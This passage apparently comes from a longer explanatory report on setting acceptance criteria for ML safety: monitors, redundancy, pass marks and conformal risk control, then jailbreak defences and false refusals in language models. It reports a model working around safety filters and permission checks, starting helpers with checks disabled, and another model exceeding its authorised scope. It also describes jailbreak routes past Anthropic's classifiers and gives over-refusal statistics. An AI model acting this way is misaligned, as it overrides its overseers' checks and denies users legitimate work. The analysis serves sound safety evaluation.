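
The confirmation rule also affects false alarms, which the derivation leaves out. Suppose the detector wrongly reports a sign in 5% of images that contain none. Under the 6-of-12 rule, about 1 in 90,000 such sequences would produce a false alarm. Requiring only 3 detections would raise the tolerable miss rate to almost 30%, but about 1 sequence in 50 would then produce a false alarm, often enough that a pilot would soon ignore the system.

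The formula assumes that misses in different images are independent, but misses in consecutive images of the same sign are not. Suppose that 1% of signs are so faded that the detector misses them every time, and that it misses the other signs in 9.1% of images. Its average miss rate is 10%, well within the limit, but it fails to report at least 1% of signs, which is fifty times the tolerable rate.

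*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* acknowledges the correlation but argues that the derived requirements still meet the safety objective "by construction", because engineers assume independence only when setting the requirements, not when verifying them. The faded signs show that the per-image limit alone does not ensure this. Engineers also have to verify the limit for the whole sequence, which the paper lists as a separate requirement. At 95% confidence, that takes about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a failure.

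### Monitors, redundancy and fallbacks

Burton counts a wrong output as a safety failure only if the rest of the system does not compensate for it. If the model makes dangerous errors at rate p and a monitor catches a share m of them, the system's failure rate is p(1 − m). With a monitor that catches 99% of these errors, the model can make them in up to 1 in 100 cases and still meet a system limit of 1 failure in 10,000.

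In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) argue that with an independent monitor, developers can treat the learned model as if it had no safety role, provided they build the monitor as rigorously as they would otherwise have had to build the model. The monitor stops the system or substitutes a safe output when it detects danger.

The share m must be measured on the model's own errors. A monitor might catch 99% of errors in a general test but only half of those in fog, because it relies on the same camera as the model. If the model fails in 1% of foggy cases, the system fails in 0.5% of them, which is fifty times the limit. A fallback also needs a safe state, such as stopping, which is possible for a taxiing aircraft but not for one about to land. Engineers must not count a fallback twice. The sign detector's limit is already lenient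 because the pilot is watching, so they cannot relax it again for the same reason.

Redundancy promises a larger gain. Suppose two networks look for the same obstacle and the system fails only if both miss it. For a system limit of 1 in a million, two independent networks may each fail once in 1,000 cases. But Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, show that for small p, the system's failure rate is about

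ρp + p²,

where ρ is the correlation between the two networks' failures. With p at 1 in 1,000, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the system fail eleven times as often as the limit allows. With a correlation of 0.6, it fails about 600 times as often, and the second network has prevented only 40% of the first one's failures.

Correlations of that size are realistic. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and on CIFAR-10, and measured correlations between 0.57 and 0.74. Changing the architecture or the random starting values made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate images lowered the correlation. On CIFAR-10 it fell from about 0.74 to 0.65, but the networks' average accuracy also fell, from 72% to 66%. These averages imply that using separate images made the combined system worse on CIFAR-10, because both networks would fail together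 on about 26% of images instead of 23%.

In further experiments, networks given views of three-dimensional digits from different directions made less correlated errors, but the errors were still far from independent. Pairing a camera with radar may reduce the correlation further, since the two sensors differ physically, but the experiments did not test this. Morikawa and Matsubara recommend three or more networks with different designs, data and development teams, and they too say the benefit depends on independence.

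Proving independence takes more test cases than testing the pair directly. By the formula Gottschalk and colleagues give, showing at 95% confidence that the correlation is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3.8 million cases, even if it is actually zero. Testing the pair directly against the limit of 1 in a million takes 3 million cases without a failure. A developer who cannot run enough cases for the direct test therefore cannot avoid it by verifying independence instead.

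### From the limit to the pass mark

A model whose measured failure rate is exactly at the limit has roughly an even chance of being worse than the limit, so the pass mark has to be stricter. For the sign detector, the limit is 12.4% and the pass mark is 10%. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* also requires the test to measure the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, half the gap between the limit and the pass mark, with a probability of 99.9%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a test size of 26,393 independent images.

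The test could be much smaller. With the exact binomial bound, about 1,800 independent images are enough to show, at 99.9% confidence, that a model with a measured rate of 10% is within the limit. Halving the gap between the measured rate and the limit multiplies the number of images needed by about four, as does using Hoeffding's inequality instead of the exact bound.

Developers can also fix the size of the test first and then calculate the pass mark. With a miss-rate limit of 12.4%, 1,000 independent images and 95% confidence, the exact bound allows at most 106 misses, so the pass mark is 10.6%. This accounts only for random error. The test images may also be easier than real ones. If this could make the test understate the miss rate by up to 2 percentage points, the testers should first lower the limit to 10.4%. The test then allows at most 87 misses, a pass mark of 8.7%. A larger test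 would raise the pass mark towards 10.4%, but never above it.

Measured robust accuracy should exceed the required value by a margin that allows for attacks nobody has tried yet. No formula gives the size of this margin, but past experience gives a rough idea. Adaptive attacks lowered the scores of the three MeanSparse networks on RobustBench by 2.2 to 3.1 percentage points, so a developer who has run only the standard attacks should want a margin at least that large.

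### Five rules for combining clean and robust accuracy

Even with limits on both kinds of error, developers may have to choose between a more accurate model and a more robust one. Two CIFAR-10 classifiers from Bunzel's comparison illustrate this choice. Model A, the best standard model, has 99.5% clean accuracy and an assumed robust accuracy of 0%. Model B, the most robust model, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Let c be clean accuracy, r robust accuracy, q the share of inputs that attackers alter, and K₀ and K₁ the losses from an error on an ordinary and an attacked input, respectively.

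| Rule | Formula | Choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate floors | Accept if c ≥ c_min and r ≥ r_min | B with floors of 90% and 70%; neither with 95% and 70% |
| Weighted sum | Highest wc + (1 − w)r | A if w is above 92.7%, otherwise B |
| One measure, with a floor on the other | Highest r among models with c ≥ c_min | B with a floor of 93%; A with a floor of 95% |
| Expected loss | Lowest (1 − q)K₀(1 − c) + qK₁(1 − r) | Depends on q and K₁/K₀ |
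| Worst case | Lowest value of the larger of K₀(1 − c) and K₁(1 − r) | B if K₁ is at least as large as K₀ |

Separate minimum scores for accuracy and robustness are easy to explain and audit, and a high score on one measure cannot hide a failure on the other. But they do not rank the models that pass, and they exclude a model that falls 0.1 points short on one measure, however good it is on the other. They also give developers no reason to improve a model once it passes. Safety engineers often address this by also requiring developers to keep reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

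A weighted sum ranks the models, but it lets strength on one measure offset any weakness on the other. With a weight of 95% on clean accuracy, model A wins although every attack on it succeeds. The sum can also rule out sensible compromises. Suppose a model C has 97% clean and 25% robust accuracy. Neither A nor B beats it on both measures, but whatever the weights, one of them has a higher weighted sum.

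Maximising robust accuracy subject to a floor on clean accuracy can find model C, which is the best of the three when the floor is 95%. But the rule is too sensitive to the floor, since it may select a model with clean accuracy as low as the floor allows for a tiny gain in robustness. Picking the best of many settings also favours those that scored well by chance. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) warns that the true risk may therefore exceed a limit that the measured risk meets.

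The worst-case rule needs no estimate of how common attacks are. However, robust accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy, so with equal costs the rule picks the most robust model. It would rank a model with 76% on both measures above model B, even when attacks are rare enough to make B the better choice. Expected loss avoids this by accounting for how often each kind of input occurs, but it requires figures for q and the costs.

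### The break-even attack rate

Under expected loss, model B is better once the errors it prevents on attacked inputs cost more than those it adds on ordinary ones. If Δc is A's lead in clean accuracy, Δr is B's lead in robust accuracy, and an error on an attacked input costs k times as much as one on an ordinary input, the two models break even at

q = Δc/(Δc + kΔr).

Δc is 5.9 points and Δr is 75.28 points. If all errors count equally, B is better once attackers alter more than 7.3% of inputs. If errors on attacked inputs count 100 times as much as other errors, B is better once attackers alter more than 0.08% of inputs, or about 1 in 1,300.

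For example, suppose attackers alter 1,000 of 100,000 inputs. Model A makes 495 errors on the ordinary inputs and 1,000 on the attacked ones, while model B makes 6,336 and 247. If all errors count equally, A is better, with 1,495 errors against 6,583. If an error on an attacked input counts as much as 100 errors on ordinary inputs, B is better, with a weighted total of 31,036 against A's 100,495.

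*When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) introduced this comparison, with equal costs, for an early adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The break-even rate was about 17%. Model B's rate is lower because of progress since then.

The break-even rate depends heavily on the baseline. A developer who could only run a WideResNet-28-10, with 96.0% clean accuracy, would lose 2.4 points of clean accuracy by choosing B, and the break-even rate would fall from 7.3% to 3.1%. With the original baseline, using B's robust accuracy under an adaptive attack (73.10%) would raise the rate only to 7.5%.

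### When attackers respond to the choice

The formula treats q as a fact about the world, like the share of foggy days. But attackers decide whether to attack, and their decision depends on which model they face. Samsinger and colleagues therefore analyse the choice as a game. Attacking pays if the success rate is higher than

(cost of an attack + penalty for failure)/(reward for success + penalty for failure).

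Suppose this is 50%, and attackers can reach 20% of the inputs. Every attack on model A succeeds, so they attack all the inputs they can reach, and A's overall accuracy falls to 79.6%. Only 24.7% of attacks on model B would succeed, so they don't attack it, and its accuracy is 93.6%. A developer who runs B, observes no attacks and enters q = 0 into the formula will switch to A, and the attacks will resume.

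If neither side knows what the other will do, both settle into mixed strategies. The developer uses A about a third of the time, attackers alter 7.3% of the inputs, and overall accuracy is 92.3%. A developer who publicly commits to B does better, because attackers can see that attacking isn't worthwhile. An acceptance criterion that sets a minimum robust accuracy can serve as such a commitment.

Samsinger and colleagues think that attacks take few resources and are seldom punished, so attackers nearly always gain by attacking. The developer should therefore set q to the share of inputs attackers can reach, instead of the attack rate observed so far. They expect this share to be small in many applications, which would favour the standard model. But this conclusion relies on their assumption that all errors do equal harm. An attacker who can reach only 1 input in 1,000 will choose the inputs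 where an error does the most harm.

### When neither model is good enough

A break-even rate only compares two models, so the better one may still be unacceptable. Suppose the hazard analysis tolerates errors on at most 1% of inputs, and attackers can reach 1% of inputs. If model A then errs on 1.5% of inputs and model B on 6.6%, both exceed the limit.

B's robust accuracy may also sound more reassuring than it is. If each attacked picture has a 24.7% chance of fooling the model, an attacker who can try ten unrelated pictures has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. When a single success opens a lock, the number of attempts matters more than the accuracy, so the system has to limit attempts.

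Burton describes safety assurance with conflicting criteria as an optimisation problem in which developers repeatedly set the criteria, collect evidence and improve the system. He expects that for many applications this will produce a convincing safety argument only if developers restrict the operating conditions or accept that the function will sometimes be unavailable. For the two classifiers, that could mean accepting images only from cameras that attackers cannot reach, or sending uncertain cases to a person. If no such change is enough, the developer should deploy neither model.

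### Setting an operating point with a guarantee

Many models have a setting that can be adjusted after training to trade one kind of error for another. For instance, a detector gives each object a score and reports those above a cut-off, so lowering the cut-off reduces misses but increases false alarms. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to choose such a setting so that the average loss on future cases stays below a limit α.

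Let λ be the setting, with higher values more cautious, and let the loss on each case lie between 0 and 1 and never rise as λ rises. The developer runs the model on n calibration cases, which nobody used for training, and picks the smallest λ for which

(total loss on the n cases + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the next case as a miss. With 1,000 cases and a 5% limit on missed signs, the developer can lower the cut-off until the detector misses no more than 49. With fewer than 19 cases, no cut-off meets the limit, because the added 1 alone puts the calculated miss rate above 5%.

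The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets as well as future cases, so it is weaker than a confidence bound. With 1,000 calibration cases, the true miss rate will exceed 5% almost half the time, though usually by less than a percentage point. With 19, it has a 14% chance of exceeding 10%.

The error limit is also an average over kinds of input. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) tested a closely related conformal method on a system that grants or denies access. At a 5% limit on wrongly granted requests, the system still granted 4.58% of the requests that it should have denied without exception. Lowering the limit to 0.5% only reduced this to 0.37%, so a rule that allows no exceptions needs a separate check.

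*Learn then Test*, a method from a 2021 paper of the same name, gives a stronger guarantee: with a chosen confidence, say 95%, the true risk of the selected setting is below the limit. The developer lists candidate settings and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that its risk is above the limit. A setting qualifies only if the test rejects this hypothesis, and the developer may choose any qualifying setting, for example the one with the fewest false alarms.

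The method also has to correct for the number of settings it tests. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error probability equally among the candidates:

| Method, with 1,000 cases and a 5% limit | Most misses allowed |
|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 49 |
| Learn then Test, one setting | 38 |
| Learn then Test, 20 settings | 31 |

*Pareto Testing* reduces this burden by splitting the calibration data. The developer uses one part to find the settings that no other setting beats on every measure, then tests only those on the other part. This suits the choice between clean and robust accuracy, where each can have its own limit. Basic conformal risk control cannot handle a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, because the sum may rise as the setting becomes more cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends it to such losses.

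### Why attacks break the guarantee

Conformal risk control requires the calibration cases and the next case to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) lists this among the theorem's conditions. The usual form of Learn then Test assumes that calibration and future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution.

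Even images from one journey fit this assumption poorly. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance, therefore treats each machine's whole history as one case. The monitor needs at least 19 complete histories for a 5% limit, however many readings each one contains.

An attacker violates the assumption because the altered input differs systematically from the calibration cases. Suppose a developer calibrates a detector to miss 5% of signs, and an attacker then alters one sign in ten so that the detector misses it. The overall miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%, so the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

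Developers can instead calibrate on attacked inputs. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that exchangeability does not require unaltered data, so the guarantee holds if the same attack has altered both the calibration and the future inputs. Real attackers, however, may use a different one. Qian and Xing (2025) relax the condition somewhat in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*. With a suitable attack during calibration, the error rate stays within a chosen band over a range of attack strengths.

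A firmer solution replaces the loss on each calibration case with the largest loss that any permitted change could cause. The guarantee then covers every attack within the threat model, but the developer has to compute or bound that largest loss, which is as hard as proving robustness. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces the computation for systems that decide whether to trust each prediction. It calibrates a quick check so that, on average, at most 5% of all inputs have a prediction that an attacker has changed and the check still approves. On ImageNet, with a very small attack limit, the quick check approved 56% of images after one run of the network. A full certificate approved 70% but needed 1,950 runs. The quick check gives no assurance about any particular image or class, so it suits a criterion that limits the average rate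 of failure better than one that protects every user.

### Who should set the weights

Statistical methods can keep a risk below α, but they cannot determine what α should be. Gottschalk and colleagues start from the death rate on German roads in 2019, which was about one death per 250 million kilometres driven. They assume that the public expects machines to be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers, and that perception errors may account for between a tenth and a half of the remaining risk. Depending on the values chosen, the limit for the perception system ranges from one death per 5 billion kilometres to one per 250 billion. They describe the multipliers as ad hoc and call for ethics research and public debate on them.

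Developers know best what is technically achievable, but they profit from a lenient limit. Gottschalk and colleagues believe that automated cars could become safer than human drivers, but they write that the beliefs of enthusiastic experts cannot replace evidence. Regulators are more independent, but if they set a single limit for many products, it would fit most of them badly. The people exposed to the risk have the strongest claim to help set the criterion, though they usually have the least influence on it.

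People also disagree about whether all harms can be measured on one scale. The German government's ethics commission on automated driving wrote that protecting people takes precedence over all other considerations of utility. Taken literally, this rules out trading any risk to life for convenience. But the commission would approve automated systems if they cause less harm overall than human drivers, which requires adding up harms, at least those of the same kind. Writing about medical software, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues noted that some ethicists reject weighing a death against efficiency at all.

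Those who favour a common scale can reply that every decision implies an exchange rate anyway, and that stating the rate at least lets others challenge it. If attackers alter 1% of inputs, a developer who chooses model A over model B treats an error on an attacked input as less than about 8 times as bad as an error on an ordinary one. Separate floors also imply a rate, since someone still has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up for the required robustness.

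But an implied rate does not show that the trade was fair. Model B's extra errors fall on everyone who uses the system, while attacks on model A may harm a few people whom attackers single out. Two models with the same expected loss can therefore distribute harm very differently. Checking the risk to each group against a limit can reveal this difference, which is a reason to keep some floors even when expected loss decides among the models that meet them.

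The parties can sometimes agree on a model without agreeing on the weights. At an attack rate of 1%, everyone who thinks an error on an attacked input is at least 10 times as bad as an ordinary one will prefer model B. At 0.1%, only those who think it is more than about 78 times as bad will, so people with weights of 10 and 10,000 would choose differently. Before the decision, developers can publish the weight at which the preferred model changes for each attack rate, so that a regulator can see whether the dispute over weights affects the choice.

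## Language models: blocking attacks and refusing legitimate requests

A language model that can explain how to make a medicine may also be able to explain how to make a poison. Developers use safety training to teach models to refuse harmful requests. Many also add a filter, a separate classifier that reads the conversation and can stop it. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get past these defences.

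For a language model, robustness is the share of harmful requests that it blocks under attack. The main drawback of defences is false refusals, where the model or its filter declines legitimate requests, but defences can also reduce the model's capability and use computing time. As with a detector, developers can move a filter's cut-off to miss fewer attacks but refuse more legitimate requests, or the reverse. The threat model is harder to define than for images because an attacker can write any text. A measured block rate therefore depends on who attacked, how skilfully and for how long.

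### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built filters to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developers begin with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary language. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model writes example conversations on each topic, and the developers add translated, paraphrased and disguised versions. They use these conversations to train one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to check the answer as Claude writes it.

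To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a domain. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype was unusable because it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

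For a later version, limited to chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of cut-offs for the two classifiers. They considered only those that raised the false-positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on one collection of long conversations and kept it to at most 5% on each of two sets of other prompts. From these, they picked the one that caught the most jailbreaks. This applies the previous section's rule of maximising one measure subject to a limit on another.

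With classifiers, the model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from the classifiers' training data, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. That is only 19 more refusals, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The rise in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

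The choice of attacks matters at least as much as the sample size. Safety training alone stopped 14% of these attempts but about 86% of a sample of prompts from the prize competition. The first set was much harder because the developers had composed it from known techniques and kept only attempts that worked on a model without safety training. Scoring also matters, because many competitors earned points with long, technical answers that would have been of little use to someone building a weapon.

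### A cheaper successor

Anthropic's researchers later found ways to disguise a conversation so that neither classifier detected it, because one checked only the prompt and the other only the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that checks the answer together with the prompt. This took 50% more compute than the pair, so the researchers looked for ways to avoid using it on every conversation.

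Their final system begins with a linear probe, which adds almost no computation because it calculates a weighted sum of signals that the language model already produces as it writes. If the probe's score is high, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. For a month from 1 December 2025, the developers ran the system on live traffic in a shadow deployment, which records what a filter would do without letting it block anything. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic and the system flagged 0.05%, so only about 1 in 110 of the exchanges passed on would have led to a refusal. The probe can therefore raise many false alarms without causing many refusals, but the larger classifier cannot correct the probe's misses because it never receives those exchanges.

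| System | Computing cost of the filter | Serious jailbreaks found | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The costs are relative to those of the old filters, not those of the language model. A jailbreak counted as serious if it produced answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

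The final system clearly saves a lot of computing time, though it reduces refusals by less than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the old pair refused only 0.073% of traffic. Two of the systems they tried along the way also refused less than the final one.

The evidence for greater robustness is also weaker than the table suggests. If the old pair and the final system were equally easy to break, the final system would still have one or none of the 14 jailbreaks about 15% of the time by chance. Even this calculation treats attempts as independent, although one tester may send thousands of variations on a single idea. In 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Nobody in the prize programme found one for the two classifiers in sequence either, but expert testers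 outside the programme did, with automated tools and substantial effort.

A successful jailbreak can leave the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised difficult science questions in two different ways, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with the other. Attackers may find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Why most blocked requests can be legitimate

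Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests but also blocks 0.5% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter blocks 95 of them. It also blocks about 5,000 of the 999,900 legitimate requests. Fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks are harmful, even though both error rates look low.

In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful, s the share of those that the filter catches and f its false-positive rate,

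share of blocks that are correct = πs/(πs + (1 − π)f).

| Harmful requests | False-positive rate | Correct blocks per million | False blocks per million | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 9,500 | 4,950 | 66% |

Catching every harmful request would hardly change the first row, because only 100 of the 5,100 blocks would be correct, which is still under 2%. For most blocks to be correct at this base rate, the false-positive rate has to be below about 1 in 10,500.

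A filter can be worth having even if nearly all its blocks are mistakes. The filter in the first row refuses about 53 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stops. Under the expected-loss rule, it is worth using if answering a harmful request does more than 53 times as much damage as refusing a legitimate one. Most people would probably accept this ratio for requests about nerve gas but not for requests for offensive jokes.

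The refusal rates on ordinary traffic include both correct and false blocks. At 0.05%, the final system would block 500 requests in a million. If 1 in 10,000 requests were harmful, at most 100 of those blocks could be correct, and at least 400 would be false refusals. Estimating the real share of harmful requests would take a lot of labelling, since at that rate a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about one.

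### Who gets refused

An average over all traffic can hide a high refusal rate for a small group of users. If 1 request in 1,000 comes from a security professional, and a filter refuses 30% of those requests and no others, the overall refusal rate is 0.03%.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured how often language models refuse legitimate requests from people who defend computer systems:

| Task | Requests refused |
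|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to incidents | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The study also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. Classifiers given a numerical representation of a prompt's meaning ranked a refused prompt above an answered one about 83% of the time, while those given only explicit keywords did little better than chance. Defenders therefore cannot expect to avoid refusals just by changing a few words, because much of their work resembles an attacker's in substance.

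*BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether models could screen biological sequences for hazards, a legitimate task even when the sequence encodes a toxin. Some models often declined to make any judgement:

| Model | Declined to judge toxins | Declined to judge harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The number of toxins that Opus 4.8 declined to judge was within the margin of error of Sonnet 5's, but Opus 4.8 declined to judge far fewer harmless sequences. Haiku 4.5 never declined, but it was useless as a screener because it approved every sequence except one, which was harmless.

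As with METR's time horizons, the result depends on the scoring rule. The measured share of toxins detected changes by a factor of about ten depending on whether the tester excludes the cases a model declined to judge or counts them as detections. Counting them recovers some information, because models decline to judge toxins more often than other sequences, but it also credits a model with screening sequences it never examined.

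Both studies chose material close to what developers want to block, so their figures are little guide to how often models refuse requests for recipes or homework help. But they show why a criterion should set a separate limit on false refusals for each group of professionals expected to rely on the model.

### Instructions, fallbacks and lost capability

Developers can also change how cautious a model is through the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results with and without the Claude.ai system prompt. The tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, with production filters switched off.

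| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, without → with instructions | Legitimate requests refused, without → with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% → 99.53% | 0% → 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% → 99.54% | 0.01% → 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% → 98.54% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% |

The instructions made every model both safer and more likely to refuse legitimate requests, but the gain in safety relative to the increase in refusals varied between models. With instructions, Fable 5.1 did better than Sonnet 5 on both measures. The tests used single requests without deliberate jailbreaks, so the results are closer to clean accuracy than to robust accuracy. Anthropic also graded strictly, counting many answers as harmful for including procedural detail even though they discouraged drug use.

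Filters can lower a model's scores on ordinary tests as well. Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model, but Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. When Fable 5.1's filter flagged a security task, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over. The loss of 5.1 points would probably have been larger if Fable 5.1 had simply stopped. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, flagged tasks scored zero.

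This comparison does not measure how much safety training reduces capability, because both versions have had the same training. To measure that, a developer would have to compare the released model with a version trained only to be helpful, using harmless tasks and no filters. Anthropic makes helpful-only versions for its risk tests. An independent group would need access to one to do the same comparison.

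### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately set the security filter to block many requests that were probably harmless, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls a safety margin. A request near the cut-off is hard to classify, and a jailbreak may lower its score slightly. If the cut-off is well within the range of scores for harmless requests, a small error or a weak jailbreak lets through only harmless requests.

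Anthropic chose a wide margin partly because it estimated that, for biology, waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed users' access to Fable 5 by weeks or months. It also tried safeguards that users couldn't see. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that hidden safeguards could be narrower, with very few false positives, because attackers couldn't probe them as easily. It then called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Hidden safeguards also make outside testing harder, because testers can't count interventions they can't see.

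The safety margin soon became part of a dispute over what counts as a failure. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic maintained that the method reached only into the safety margin, because every weaker model it tested could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter that blocks the method in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that the filter also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

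Counting successful jailbreaks would give this case the same weight as one that helped someone build a new weapon. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. Companies and governments have not agreed on one. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that rates known failures of its own model as minor, which is a good reason for outsiders to help write it.

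Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's security filter and found no universal jailbreak. In four sessions, however, the testers obtained a working exploit by combining material from permitted requests with help from a weaker model. A test that scores each request separately would record no failure in such a session. Another company, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful questions and obtained no useful answers. At 95% confidence, that puts the success rate below about 3% for this attacker and this kind of question, but a different attacker might succeed more often.

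### Different safeguards for different users

A single cut-off applies equally to a stranger and a hospital's security team. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public in September 2026 and restricts direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations. The public version may search source code for vulnerabilities but not compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. It must not write exploits. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers the security requests that the filter blocks, so a false refusal harms the user less.

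The expected-loss rule shows why the same request may deserve different answers depending on who sends it. Suppose a filter gives a request a score that is 200 times as common among harmful requests as among legitimate ones. If 1 in 10,000 requests from the public is harmful, this one has about a 2% chance of being harmful. If only 1 in a million requests from vetted users is harmful, the chance is about 0.02%. Suppose also that answering a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a legitimate one. Refusing is then better when the chance that a request is harmful exceeds about 0.1%, so the filter should block the request from the public and allow the one from a vetted user.

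The result depends on how good the vetting is. If criminals can steal an approved account, the share of harmful requests from vetted accounts may be much higher than the developer assumed. Vetting also excludes people. When Mythos 5.1 was released, only a set of US organisations could use it, and defenders elsewhere had to use the stricter versions.

OpenAI has taken a similar approach. In August 2026, when many defenders were complaining of high refusal rates across the leading models, it offered vetted defenders a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In September it limited the most advanced security features of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyber capability, to a small group of testers. It warned other users that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate activity, according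 to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version can review code for security flaws but blocks the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

The testers include the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the testers to Fortune (2026). The company plans to widen access through Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* describes as a programme for approved defenders with safeguards suited to their work. It will do so once it is confident that Astra has "the right calibration", but nobody outside OpenAI can check this without knowing the permitted error rates.

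### GPT-6.1 Astra and the missing pass marks

Restricting access helps when the danger comes from the user, but much less when a model goes beyond its instructions while working for an honest user. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

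"Not reliably" could mean one failure in ten tasks or one in ten thousand. Without the failure rate, the limit and the number of tests, outsiders cannot tell whether the model missed a threshold OpenAI had fixed in advance or managers decided after seeing the results. They also cannot tell how much the model would have to improve before OpenAI released it.

Anthropic decided to release Mythos 5.1 despite some behaviour of this general kind. Monitoring during internal use found the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, and occasionally starting helper programs with the checks disabled. Anthropic puts such cases at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and concludes that the model was trying to finish its users' tasks, not pursuing a goal of its own. A rate just under 0.01% would still mean almost 100 cases per million completions. The two companies' decisions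 may both be sound, but their public descriptions do not give a common measure for comparing them.

More is publicly known about how developers set filters than about how they decide whether to release a model. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues published the false-positive limits they used to choose cut-offs. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic has published the categories it blocks and compared block rates on selected samples of security work. Its headline figure is that users of its programming tool can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5's earlier safeguards. Anthropic attributes part of the fall to its decision to allow searches for vulnerabilities. That part therefore comes from a change in which requests are allowed, and would have occurred even if the filter had become no better at distinguishing permitted requests from forbidden ones.
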